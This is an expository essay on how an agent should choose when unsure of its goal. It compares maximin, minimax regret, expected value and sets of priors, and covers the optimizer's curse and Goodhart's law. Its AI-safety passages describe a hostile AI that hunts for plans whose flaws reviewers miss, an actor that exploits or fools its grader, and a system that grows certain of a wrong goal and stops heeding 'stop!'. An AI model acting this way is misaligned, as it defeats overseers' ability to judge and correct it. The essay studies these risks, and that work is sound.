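# When an agent should treat uncertainty about its goals as an adversary

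## What it means to treat an uncertain goal as an adversary

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Decision theorists usually take the goal as settled and ask how the agent should act when it is unsure about the world. In a harder version of the problem, the agent is also unsure about the goal. It has several candidate goals, each a reward or utility function that might be the right one, and it has to act before it finds out which one is. It can average over the candidates, or it can plan as though an adversary will look at its plan and then pick the candidate under which that plan does worst. Statisticians introduced this imagined adversary in the 1940s, and researchers in control engineering and machine learning have since used it heavily.

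### Agents, policies and doubtful goals

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a starting distribution, and a reward function that attaches a number to each step. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, possibly by giving a probability to each action. Its score is the expected sum of all the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per period. For a fixed policy π this works out as a weighted sum,

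$$U(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for doing so. The score is linear in the reward function. A policy's score under a fifty-fifty blend of two reward functions is therefore the average of its two separate scores, and most of the mathematics of uncertain goals rests on that fact.

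A small table with one row per action can represent problems of any length. Savage (1972) illustrates this with poker in *The Foundations of Statistics*. A player could in principle write in a notebook what to do in every situation that might come up. The whole game then reduces to a single choice among such notebooks, each of which is a policy.

An agent's uncertainty about its goal often comes from an incomplete instruction. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that a full reward function needs an exact number for every state and action, and that people find it extremely hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences. They add that people easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other states. In practice, the agent has a set of reward functions that fit the bounds, answers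 and observed behaviour available to it.

A proxy reward, a written or learned reward that stands in for what someone wants, causes a different sort of doubt. A designer who wants a tutoring program to make pupils understand algebra may reward it for test marks, because a computer can count marks. The reward function is complete and precise, but it may still be the wrong one. Most lessons that raise marks also improve understanding, but teaching to the test can raise marks without helping pupils understand algebra.

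Evidence about what a person wants can also conflict or be insufficient. An agent might try to infer someone's goal from their behaviour, but because people make mistakes, it needs a theory of how that person turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for every reward function and every pattern of behaviour, some such theory connects the two. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Without assumptions about the person's rationality, observing behaviour cannot rule out any goal. Moral doubt is different because there may be nobody to ask. For example, an agent may give some credence to the view that only total welfare counts and some to the view that certain promises bind regardless of the consequences.

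### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a software agent's owner has told it to free up space on a shared drive. The old project files are junk under candidate goal G1, but the owner would want them kept under G2. The agent can delete all the old files (action A), delete the drafts and keep the final versions (B), or delete only temporary files (C).

| Action | Score under G1 | Score under G2 |
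| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −4 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

These numbers depend on the assumption that zero and one point mean the same under both goals, which needs its own defence. No action is best under both goals, so the agent needs a rule for choosing. The uncertainty set 𝒢 contains the goals from which the adversary may choose, here G1 and G2.

Maximin, Wald's rule, tells the agent to choose the policy whose worst score over the uncertainty set is highest:

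$$\max_{\pi} \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} U(\pi, g).$$

The worst scores are −4 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so the agent picks C.

Minimax regret, Savage's rule, works with shortfalls. The regret of a policy under a given goal is the best achievable score under that goal minus the score the policy gets, and the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \left[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi', g) - U(\pi, g)\right].$$

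The best achievable scores are 10 under G1 and 1 under G2. If the agent must choose a single action, it picks B, whose largest regret is 4. The definition has not changed over the years. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to finite sets of decision processes that may differ in rewards, dynamics or both.

The Bayesian rule, expected value, also needs a probability for each goal. The agent weights each policy's score under a goal by that goal's probability and picks the policy with the highest sum. If p is the probability of G1, then A is worth 14p − 4, B is worth 6p, and C is worth 1. At p = 0.8 the agent picks A. It switches from A to B when p falls below 1/2, and from B to C when p falls below 1/6.

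| Action | Worst score | Regret under G1 | Regret under G2 | Largest regret | Expected value at p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.0 |

So the same scores lead to three different actions, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The rules offer different things. With C the agent is sure of at least 1 point. With B it is sure that, whichever goal turns out to be right, no other action would have beaten its choice by more than 4. With A it does best on average, provided the 0.8 is sound. (Each rule also has axioms behind it, and people who disagree about the rules are often disagreeing about those.)

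### The game against the adversary

The maximin formula, read from left to right, describes a game. The agent first commits to a policy, then the adversary sees the policy and picks the goal. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. If the agent commits to A, the adversary picks G2 and the agent gets −4. If the agent commits to B, the adversary picks G2 again and the agent gets 0. If the agent commits to C, the adversary's choice makes no difference, because the agent gets 1 under either goal.

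Minimax regret is also a game, but with a different payoff. Regan and Boutilier describe an adversary who picks the reward function that maximises the agent's loss relative to the best policy for that function. Against B, this adversary picks G1, even though B scores 6 there and 0 under G2, because B falls 4 points short of the best policy under G1.

In some learning algorithms, the adversary is a component that searches an uncertainty set for the worst reward function while the agent trains. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from these methods and points out that some of the search is wasted, because many reward functions in the set lead to identical behaviour. In other cases the adversary exists only in the calculation, and no one has to believe that anyone is actually choosing the goal.

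Randomising can help the agent in such a game. Grand-Clément gives a very simple example with one state, two actions and two candidate reward functions. Each function gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. If the agent always takes the same action, its worst-case reward is 0. If it flips a fair coin each period, it averages 1/2 per period under either reward function. This works because the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but has to choose the reward function before the coin lands.

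### From the worst case to a prior

If the adversary in the coin example moves first and has to name one reward function, the agent can play the action it rewards and get 1 per period, instead of the 1/2 it got by moving first. Moving second is never a disadvantage. But if the adversary may also randomise, and announces a fifty-fifty chance of each reward function, the agent can expect only 1/2 whatever it does, so the order of play no longer matters.

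The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers the general case. In a zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side, where both players may randomise, the order of moves makes no difference to the expected result. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, put it in terms of guarantees: there is one amount, the value of the game, that one player can secure as an expected gain and the other as a limit on expected loss, even if each knows the other's strategy. For uncertain goals the result takes the form

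$$\max_{\pi} \min_{q} \sum_{g} q(g)\, U(\pi, g) = \min_{q} \max_{\pi} \sum_{g} q(g)\, U(\pi, g),$$

where q ranges over probability distributions on the candidate goals and π over policies that may randomise. Grand-Clément proves a version for any set of reward functions that is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that the set contains every blend of its members. A list of two goals is not convex, but once the adversary may randomise over the list it can produce every blend, because scores are linear in the reward.

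On the right-hand side of that equation, the adversary announces probabilities for the goals and the agent then chooses its best reply. A Bayesian agent responds in the same way to its prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing evidence. The least favourable prior is the distribution that makes the value of the best reply as low as possible, and any maximin policy is a best reply to it.

In the file example, if G1 has probability p, the agent's highest expected score is the largest of 14p − 4, 6p and 1. This stays at 1 until p reaches 1/6, rises to 3 at p = 1/2, and then rises more steeply to 10 at p = 1. The adversary therefore chooses a p between 0 and 1/6, which limits the agent to 1 point, the same score C guarantees when the agent moves first. An agent that follows maximin here acts like a Bayesian who assigns G1 a probability of at most 1/6. If the designer's evidence supports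 a probability of 0.8, choosing C gives up 6.2 points of expected value.

The one-in-six figure comes entirely from the scores and is not an estimate of anything. If C's score rises from 1 to 3 under both goals, maximin still picks C, but the range of least favourable priors now runs from 0 to 1/2, even though the evidence about the owner's wishes is the same. A least favourable prior also need not express even-handed ignorance. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) note in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that the prior that spreads probability most evenly is not in general the worst one for the agent.

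The same construction works for regret, except that the adversary now chooses the prior that maximises the expected regret of the agent's best reply. In the example this prior is p = 1/2, where A and B both have an expected regret of 2.5. But B on its own has a largest regret of 4, and A has 5. To guarantee 2.5, the agent has to play A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, which gives an expected regret of 2.5 under either goal. (Maximin gains nothing from mixing here, because no action scores more than 1 under G2.) A best reply to the least favourable prior may therefore fail to achieve the guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the general point that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a fixed prior, but that policy may fail to solve the game. They also show that an adversary who has already seen the policy need not randomise, since it can pick the single worst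 case.

Their reason for preferring regret applies directly to uncertain goals. If the adversary can choose any prior, it can choose one under which every reward is zero. Every policy then has the same worst-case score, so maximin gives the agent no guidance. Every policy also has zero regret under that prior, so an adversary trying to maximise regret has to choose a different one.

### Wald and Savage

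Both worst-case rules come from statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces maximin to a 1939 paper in which Abraham Wald proposed that statisticians minimise their maximum expected loss. In 1945 Wald recast the statistician's problem as a zero-sum game against Nature, and his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) set out the full theory. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for someone ignorant of Nature's choice to behave as if Nature were malicious, though he did not believe it was. He also used priors as a mathematical tool while refusing to treat them as real beliefs. His complete class theorem, which he proved in 1947, is that under general conditions, for any decision procedure there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well.

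Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and replaced Wald's plain loss with regret. His own 1954 book explains why with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 either way, while using it brings an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under Wald's version, the owner throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because only replacement rules out a result worse than −1. Under the regret version, throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one a regret of 9. A good enough test lowers the largest expected regret, so the owner has a reason to act on it. Savage did not stay with either rule. The first half of his 1954 book derives the expected-value rule from axioms about preference, and in a 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics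 of his day.

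## Check whether anything selects against the agent

In the shared-drive example, maximin lowers the agent's expected value by 6.2 points when the evidence for G1 is good. That loss may be worth accepting if something steers the agent towards the goal that its plan serves worst, but otherwise maximin protects against a threat that doesn't exist. A designer should therefore start by asking what could steer the agent that way.

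### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often plan for the worst case, for several distinct reasons that are easy to confuse. The most direct is that something may be optimising against them. If a hostile AI system proposes plans and ten clever people look for the catch in each one, the system will probably find a plan whose catch they miss. This is true even though very few possible plans contain such a catch, because the system is searching for those plans.

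A second reason is that most of the available options may be bad. If most policies are bad, a training process that picks almost blindly among them will probably produce a bad one. But the process doesn't favor bad policies, so if half of them were good, it would produce a good one about half the time. This is a reason to assign a high probability to bad outcomes, which the expected-value rule handles well.

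Researchers may also want a solution that works in as many conditions as possible. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A scheme that keeps messages private under that assumption also keeps them private in easier conditions, and a cryptographer who can't find one learns that the protection has to come from somewhere else.

The last main reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose a project's chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as work increases. The slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so an extra month of work does about 25 times as much good in the middle of the curve as near either end. People should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected if they think success is 95% likely, and better than expected if they think it is 5%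 likely.

Of these reasons, only the presence of an opponent justifies a maximin choice by the agent. Generality and concern with effort are reasons for researchers to study particular problems, but an agent that shares their beliefs has no reason to act as though the bad scenarios were certain. Two smaller reasons don't justify maximin either. People underestimate how long their plans will take, which is a reason to correct their estimates. And a project with a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, has a 63% chance that at least one occurs. That is a good reason to check each of them, but ordinary probability calculations already account for the risk.

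Some machine-learning researchers object that worst-case assumptions often make a problem unsolvable. No method predicts well in every possible world, since for any method there is a world where the data contradict its predictions. A policy that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, because a minimum can't exceed an average, but such a policy may not exist. A maximin agent then picks the policy whose worst case is least bad, even though it is still unacceptable. These critics usually advise assuming the worst about only one part of the problem, or aiming for low regret, which a learner can sometimes guarantee even when it can't guarantee good predictions.

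### Opponents, indifferent worlds and the agent's own search

Suppose the agent on the shared drive learns about its owner's wishes from messages, and a rival of the owner can forge some of them. If the rival knows that the agent deletes old files whenever it gets a message that they are junk, the rival will send that message when the files matter most. The probability of G2 given such a message depends on the agent's policy, so the agent can't estimate it from records made when all the messages were genuine.

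A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) describes a military version. An enemy has a limited number of landmines and places them where they are most likely to catch a vehicle. A driver who can't predict the enemy some other way has to work out the enemy's best placement and randomise the route in response. The driver faces a real adversary, but maximin fits exactly only if the opponent wants the agent to fail. A forger who only wants to sell the owner more storage would forge messages telling the agent to keep everything, so an agent that prepared for sabotage would be guarding against the wrong messages.

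Things are different if the owner simply forgot to say which files mattered. The owner's wishes were what they were before the agent compared A, B and C, and the comparison can't change them. G2 has the same probability whichever policy the agent picks. A designer with decent evidence about those wishes has no reason to swap it for the least favourable prior. (A designer with no usable probability may still want a worst-case rule, but for reasons that have nothing to do with selection.)

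An agent can also do consistently badly when nobody is hostile. Suppose it compares thousands of deletion plans and estimates how much the owner would like each one. The owner's goal doesn't change, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high. The agent's own search selects for overestimates, so the result can look like the work of an opponent.

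### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the paper's simplest illustration, three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With thirty options, the expected disappointment rises to about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

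The options in a real problem differ in value, so suppose an agent has 100 options whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its estimate of each option is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the estimates have a variance of 2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so an option with estimate Z has an average true value of Z/2. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that option's true value averages about 1.77, half of what the agent estimated, even though each of the 100 estimates was unbiased.

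If the agent halves every estimate before it chooses, the bias disappears. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Stanford's *STATS 50 Regression to the mean* gives the general formula. If the true values have mean ν and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the expected true value given the estimate is

$$E[\mu_i \mid Z_i] = \frac{\nu/\tau^2 + Z_i/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/\sigma^2}.$$

With ν = 0 and both variances equal to 1, this is Z/2.

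Halving the estimates doesn't change which of the 100 options looks best, and that option is still worth 1.77 more than one picked at random. The mistake matters when the agent compares its favourite with something outside the search. If a familiar option is certain to be worth 2.5, the agent will usually reject it for one that looks worth 3.55 but is worth 1.77.

Shrinkage can also change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box had a reliable estimate of 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their estimates were noisy and the highest was 60. Someone who allows for the noise picks the box estimated at 50. The problem eases when the options' true values are far apart, because errors then determine fewer choices. Smith and Winkler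 reported this in 2006, and their 2007 correction, which replaced wrong disappointment figures from a faulty simulation, did not change this finding.

An adversary might seem to do the same job as shrinkage. Suppose the adversary can lower each estimate to the bottom of its 95% error range by subtracting 1.96. The table shows averages for the best-looking option as the search grows.

| Options compared | Raw estimate | True worth (and shrunken estimate) | Adversary's estimate |
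| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.49 |

The adversarial estimate is far too pessimistic for the best of ten options, nearly right for the best of 100, and too optimistic for the best of 10,000. A range that covers 95% of errors before the search covers a much smaller share of the errors in the options that the search selects. Shrinkage is accurate in all three cases if the agent knows the two variances, but in practice the agent has to estimate them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments, with a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment so that some results shrink more than others.

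### Goodhart's law and the Bayesian reply

An agent with a proxy reward may be measuring the wrong quantity exactly, rather than estimating the right one noisily as in the cases so far. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart as epistemologist* returns to the law's original setting, monetary policy, where the money supply had tracked prices and economic activity fairly well until policymakers tried to steer the economy by it. The popular version is too broad, since a thermostat targets the temperature it measures and the temperature remains a good measure. The law concerns proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system, such as what a person wants.

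*Goodhart's Curse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. An agent that searches widely for high proxy scores will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. A large search space is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no ill will towards its designer, and a more capable agent searches a larger space. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that in many environments optimising a proxy beyond some point lowers the true score.

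Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a series of posts that an agent can handle much of its uncertainty about its goals by maximizing ordinary expected value, if its designer puts in everything they know. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), a robot can stand on a left or a right square, with a worthless square between them. Under one candidate goal it earns a point for each turn on the left, and under the other a point for each turn on the right. If the robot gives the left-hand goal a probability of 50.1%, it goes left and stays there. Armstrong defends this result, although it seems wrong for so small a difference to settle everything, on the grounds that someone who wanted the right-hand square would have accepted the rule before knowing which goal would come out ahead. The rule favours them half the time, and the robot wastes no turns walking back and forth.

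Against an adversary, the robot would toss a fair coin, as in Grand-Clément's two-action example, to guarantee half of the available points on average. If left has a 50.1% chance of being correct, tossing the coin instead of going left gives up only 0.1% of the available points on average. If the chance is 90%, it gives up 40%, so the case for going left depends heavily on how good the probabilities are.

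Armstrong's main argument against taking a minimum over utility functions is that anyone who does so needs a reason to expect it to work, and can use that reason to improve the Bayesian mixture. Suppose people might care about an enormous number of features of the world, but only one is vital. An agent that maximises the minimum treats every feature as vital. If one is already below its acceptable level, the agent will give up almost any amount of the others for a tiny chance of repairing it. A mixture can include a steep penalty for losing a vital feature, weighted by the probability that the feature is vital, and still allow trade-offs.

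*All I know is Goodhart* (2019), another of Armstrong's posts, works out how much a small piece of knowledge can do. Write the true goal as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If W and −W are always equally likely, the errors cancel and the agent simply maximises V. But designers usually believe something more specific. The owner of a nail factory who rewards straight pieces of metal expects a powerful agent to turn out vast quantities of metal and few nails. In other words, the owner expects the policy π_V that maximises V to do worse on the true goal than some default policy π₀. Substituting V + W for U gives

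$$E[W \mid \pi_0] - E[W \mid \pi_V] > E[V \mid \pi_V] - E[V \mid \pi_0] \geq 0.$$

The agent can now discard every W that breaks this inequality. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so it stops maximising V blindly. A commenter objected that the inequality counts against only one policy, so the agent may find another that scores almost as high on V and is just as bad. Armstrong replied that one bit of information can only help so much. That seems right, so the Bayesian reply is only as good as the information the designer has remembered to include.

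### When the prior is wrong where the search goes

Armstrong's conditions for not worrying about Goodhart's law are demanding. The true goal must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly low. The candidates must have comparable scales, and the mixture must reflect any diminishing returns. Armstrong expects the probabilities to be the main source of trouble, because what people really want is complicated, and a learning method that prefers simple goals will tend to give it too low a probability.

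The agent can often choose badly even if it is wrong about the error in just one of the 100 options. Suppose it believes that every error has a standard deviation of 1, but for one option the standard deviation is 10. That option will have the highest estimate about 36% of the time, and when it does, the estimate will average about 10. The agent halves the estimate and expects about 5, but the option is worth only about 0.1. An adversary who subtracts 1.96 from every estimate doesn't help, because that figure comes from the same faulty belief about the errors.

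The distribution of errors also matters. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when very large errors are rare enough, as with normal distributions, an extreme score usually combines error and real value. This is why the top-scoring option out of 10,000 in the table is better than the top-scoring option out of 100. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and a wider search helps the agent little or not at all.

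In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues against Armstrong that a mixture of slightly wrong goals is usually another slightly wrong goal. It may withstand more optimisation than its parts, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation. Experience can correct estimates that regularly turn out too high, but it can't do much for extreme options that the agent has hardly ever met. And if the true goal has a probability below one half, the agent may sacrifice it completely to satisfy the rest. Armstrong accepted that the true goal must be among the candidates, but replied that the agent is likely to sacrifice it only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If people lose almost everything when one important thing is missing, a mixture that includes this fact will protect that thing. Demski and Armstrong left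 open whether this could remove the problem entirely.

Uncertainty about the goal can also disappear while it is still needed. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, a designer defines human values by a formula about human brains. While the AI system knows little about brains, it stays cautious and treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about the goal. Later it studies a brain closely, works out what the formula implies, and becomes certain. If the formula was wrong, the system is now certain of the wrong goal and no longer treats the shouting as evidence. Making the system permanently uncertain isn't an easy fix, since it might then ignore all evidence about the goal or be too cautious ever to act.

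### Agents that search for flaws in their own evaluator

Some alignment researchers conclude that designers should avoid creating this kind of search. They object to agents in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade, because the actor can then gain from any flaw in the grader. They compare two children, one who cares about working hard at school and one who cares only about doing what their mother would rate as hard work. The two behave alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, they have more reason to study the mother's weak spots and eventually to find an argument that makes her give top marks for no work, while the first child has no use for such an argument.

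On this view, a pessimistic grader is a poor repair because the actor can still try to inflate a pessimistic grade. The designer has built an actor that gains from fooling the grader and a grader meant to resist it, which makes the agent's search a real opponent.

The argument is strongest against agents that search every possible plan for the highest score. A person comparing three research projects may underrate one because of a bad mood, but they aren't searching thousands of projects for the one that benefits most from the mood. The researchers accept that no agent can escape the optimizer's curse completely, and they are clearer about what to avoid than about how to train an agent that cares about the work itself. Any agent that compares plans needs some way to judge them, but a designer can limit how many plans it compares and how far those plans stray from cases where its judgments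 have proved reliable.

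## Choose between the worst case, the average and regret

A designer who has looked for an opponent and found none, or who can't put probabilities on the candidate goals, still has to give the agent a rule for choosing. Decision theorists mostly argue about rules using axioms, which are general properties that a person might want all their choices to have. It is easier to judge a property, such as whether an extra option that nobody wants can change a choice, than to judge a formula. Several theorems each show that only one formula fits a particular short list of these properties. The theorems haven't ended the argument, and Sniedovich remarks in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that experts are still divided over how to choose from a table with three options and five scenarios.

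### Dominated policies and the complete class theorem

The least disputed step is to discard dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well under every candidate goal and better under at least one. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, describe how Wald's statistician would list the possibilities, remove everything dominated, and use some further criterion to choose from the rest. They add that researchers often skip the second step because it is hard to find everything that is dominated. Skipping it does no harm when the criterion picks out a single policy, but if several policies tie, some of them may be dominated.

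In the shared-drive example, none of the three actions dominates another. In the simplest version of Wald's complete class theorem, every undominated policy maximises expected score under some prior over the candidate goals. This version assumes that there are finitely many goals, that the agent may randomise, and that the set of achievable scores is closed and bounded. With infinitely many goals, the theorem needs further conditions, and some undominated policies may only be limits of policies that are optimal under a prior.

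We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its score under G1 on the horizontal axis and its score under G2 on the vertical axis. Randomising between policies fills in the region between their points. If a policy is undominated, no achievable point lies above it and to the right, so a straight line that doesn't slope upwards can pass through its point and leave the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two goals, and those weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior. Any line that corresponds to a probability of G1 between 1/6 and 1/2 works for B. A designer who likes B because of its low regret can therefore ask whether they believe a prior in that range, and if their evidence supports 0.8, they need to explain why they still prefer B.

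Savage wrote in his 1971 preface that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. The theorem is weaker than this suggests, because it supplies a prior for each decision separately and the priors need not agree. Suppose a second drive holds old files that matter under G1 and are junk under G2, so the scores under the two goals are swapped. Maximin picks C on both drives. But C has the highest expected score on the first drive only if G1 has a probability of at most 1/6, and on the second only if G1 has a probability of at least 5/6, so no single prior supports both choices. If the scores from the two drives add up, then under either goal the agent gets 2 points, while choosing A on both drives would give it 6. A designer who wants maximin should therefore apply it once, to a policy that covers both drives, rather than to each decision separately.

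### The average and the sure-thing principle

Savage's own case for expected value starts from preferences. *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) quotes his example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result.

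Savage's formal postulate goes further. If two actions have the same consequences in some states of the world, the preference between them shouldn't depend on what those consequences are. Maximin breaks this rule. Suppose the agent is choosing between B and C, and the designer adds a third candidate goal, G3, under which both actions score 5. Under maximin, the agent still prefers C, whose worst score is 1, to B, whose worst score is 0. If both actions score −3 under G3 instead, each has a worst score of −3, and the agent loses its preference for C even though G3 gives it no reason to favor either action. Minimax regret passes this test, but it fails a similar one if some third action does much better than both under G3, because B and C can then have the same large regret.

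Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, including this one, they determine a unique probability for every event, and the person acts as though maximising expected utility with those probabilities. This result is stronger than the complete class theorem because the same prior has to serve for every decision. But the postulates only require the agent to be consistent. An agent that gives G1 a probability of 0.99 for no good reason satisfies them as well as one that has studied the owner's messages for a month. An agent that averages also puts no limit on how low its score can fall. At p = 0.8, it picks A and scores −4 one time in five.

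### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices in which many reasonable people deliberately depart from Savage's postulates. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour from either urn pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on the first urn to either bet on the second. No probabilities fit these preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on black from the first urn must think black from the second has a probability below 1/2. The same goes for red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

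A version with a single urn, which EconPort uses in its online experiments, shows the conflict with the sure-thing principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also pays in both bets, they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so according to Savage, making yellow pay in both shouldn't change which bet people prefer.

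These people systematically prefer bets whose odds they know, which are 1 in 3 for red and 2 in 3 for "black or yellow". Savage treated his postulates as maxims that readers should check against the choices they would want to make on reflection. Thoughtful people see that their choices conflict with the sure-thing principle and still don't want to change them, which counts against the principle by Savage's standard.

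### Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, found axioms that allow such choices. They keep the standard requirements that preferences are complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps, and that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their order. They require this only when the third act gives the same result in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

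The second urn shows the purpose of the last axiom. A person who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red can toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which fixes the chance of winning at 1/2, just as a coin did against the adversary. Because this mixture hedges against the unknown odds, someone who dislikes them may strictly prefer it to either bet. The usual independence axiom rules out that preference, since it requires a person who is indifferent between two bets to be indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two.

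The theorem is that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when they rank acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set C of probability distributions. The person therefore chooses an act f, which assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s, to solve

$$\max_{f}\ \min_{P \in C} \int u(f(s))\, dP(s),$$

where u is a utility function. As long as the person isn't indifferent between everything, their preferences determine C uniquely. If C holds every distribution in which black from the second urn has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour has a worst expected payoff of $40, against $50 for the first urn.

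Applied to goals, C is an uncertainty set of priors. The adversary may choose any prior in it but may not simply name a goal:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{q \in C} \sum_{g} q(g)\, U(\pi, g).$$

If the set contains every prior, this is plain maximin, and narrowing the set weakens the adversary. The table shows each action's lowest expected score in the file example for several ranges of p, the probability of G1.

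| Range of p | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 only | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1 | A |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | B |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 1 | C |
| 0 to 1 | −4 | 0 | 1 | C |

The top row is ordinary expected value and the bottom row is maximin over the bare goals. In between, a designer who can't justify p = 0.8 but is confident that p is at least 0.6 can still choose A.

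The difference is even larger when the list includes a far-fetched goal. Suppose the designer adds a goal under which C scores −100. Under maximin over bare goals, C's worst score falls from 1 to −100. If no prior in the set gives the new goal more than a 1% chance, C's lowest expected score falls only to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. A designer using bare goals therefore has to be very careful about what goes on the list, but can use a set of priors instead to include an unlikely goal and bound its influence.

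The axioms don't determine what C should contain. Two people with the same evidence can both satisfy them, one with a range from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other with a range from 0 to 1. Both also give up the sure-thing principle, which can make their choices inconsistent over time or lead them to ignore useful information.

### Regret and the menu

Savage proposed minimax regret because he found Wald's maximin rule unduly conservative, as Manski and Tetenov recount. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, compare the axioms behind the two rules. Both rules rank options completely and transitively and ignore how the states are labelled, among other shared properties. Among rules with these properties, maximin is the only one that also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's weakened independence axiom and never lets an added option reorder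 the existing ones. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies both the full independence axiom and a weaker condition on added options.

To see what full independence involves, suppose there is an even chance that an administrator archives the whole drive before the agent can act. That outcome is worth 0 under G1 and 40 under G2, whichever action the agent had chosen. The expected scores under G1 and G2 become 5 and 18 for A, 3 and 20 for B, and 0.5 and 20.5 for C. Maximin now switches from C to A because of an event that the agent can't affect. Every regret halves, so minimax regret still picks B. Someone who favours maximin can reply that the administrator has partly insured the agent against G2, and that it is reasonable to take more risk when insured. Gilboa and Schmeidler built the same taste for hedging into their axioms.

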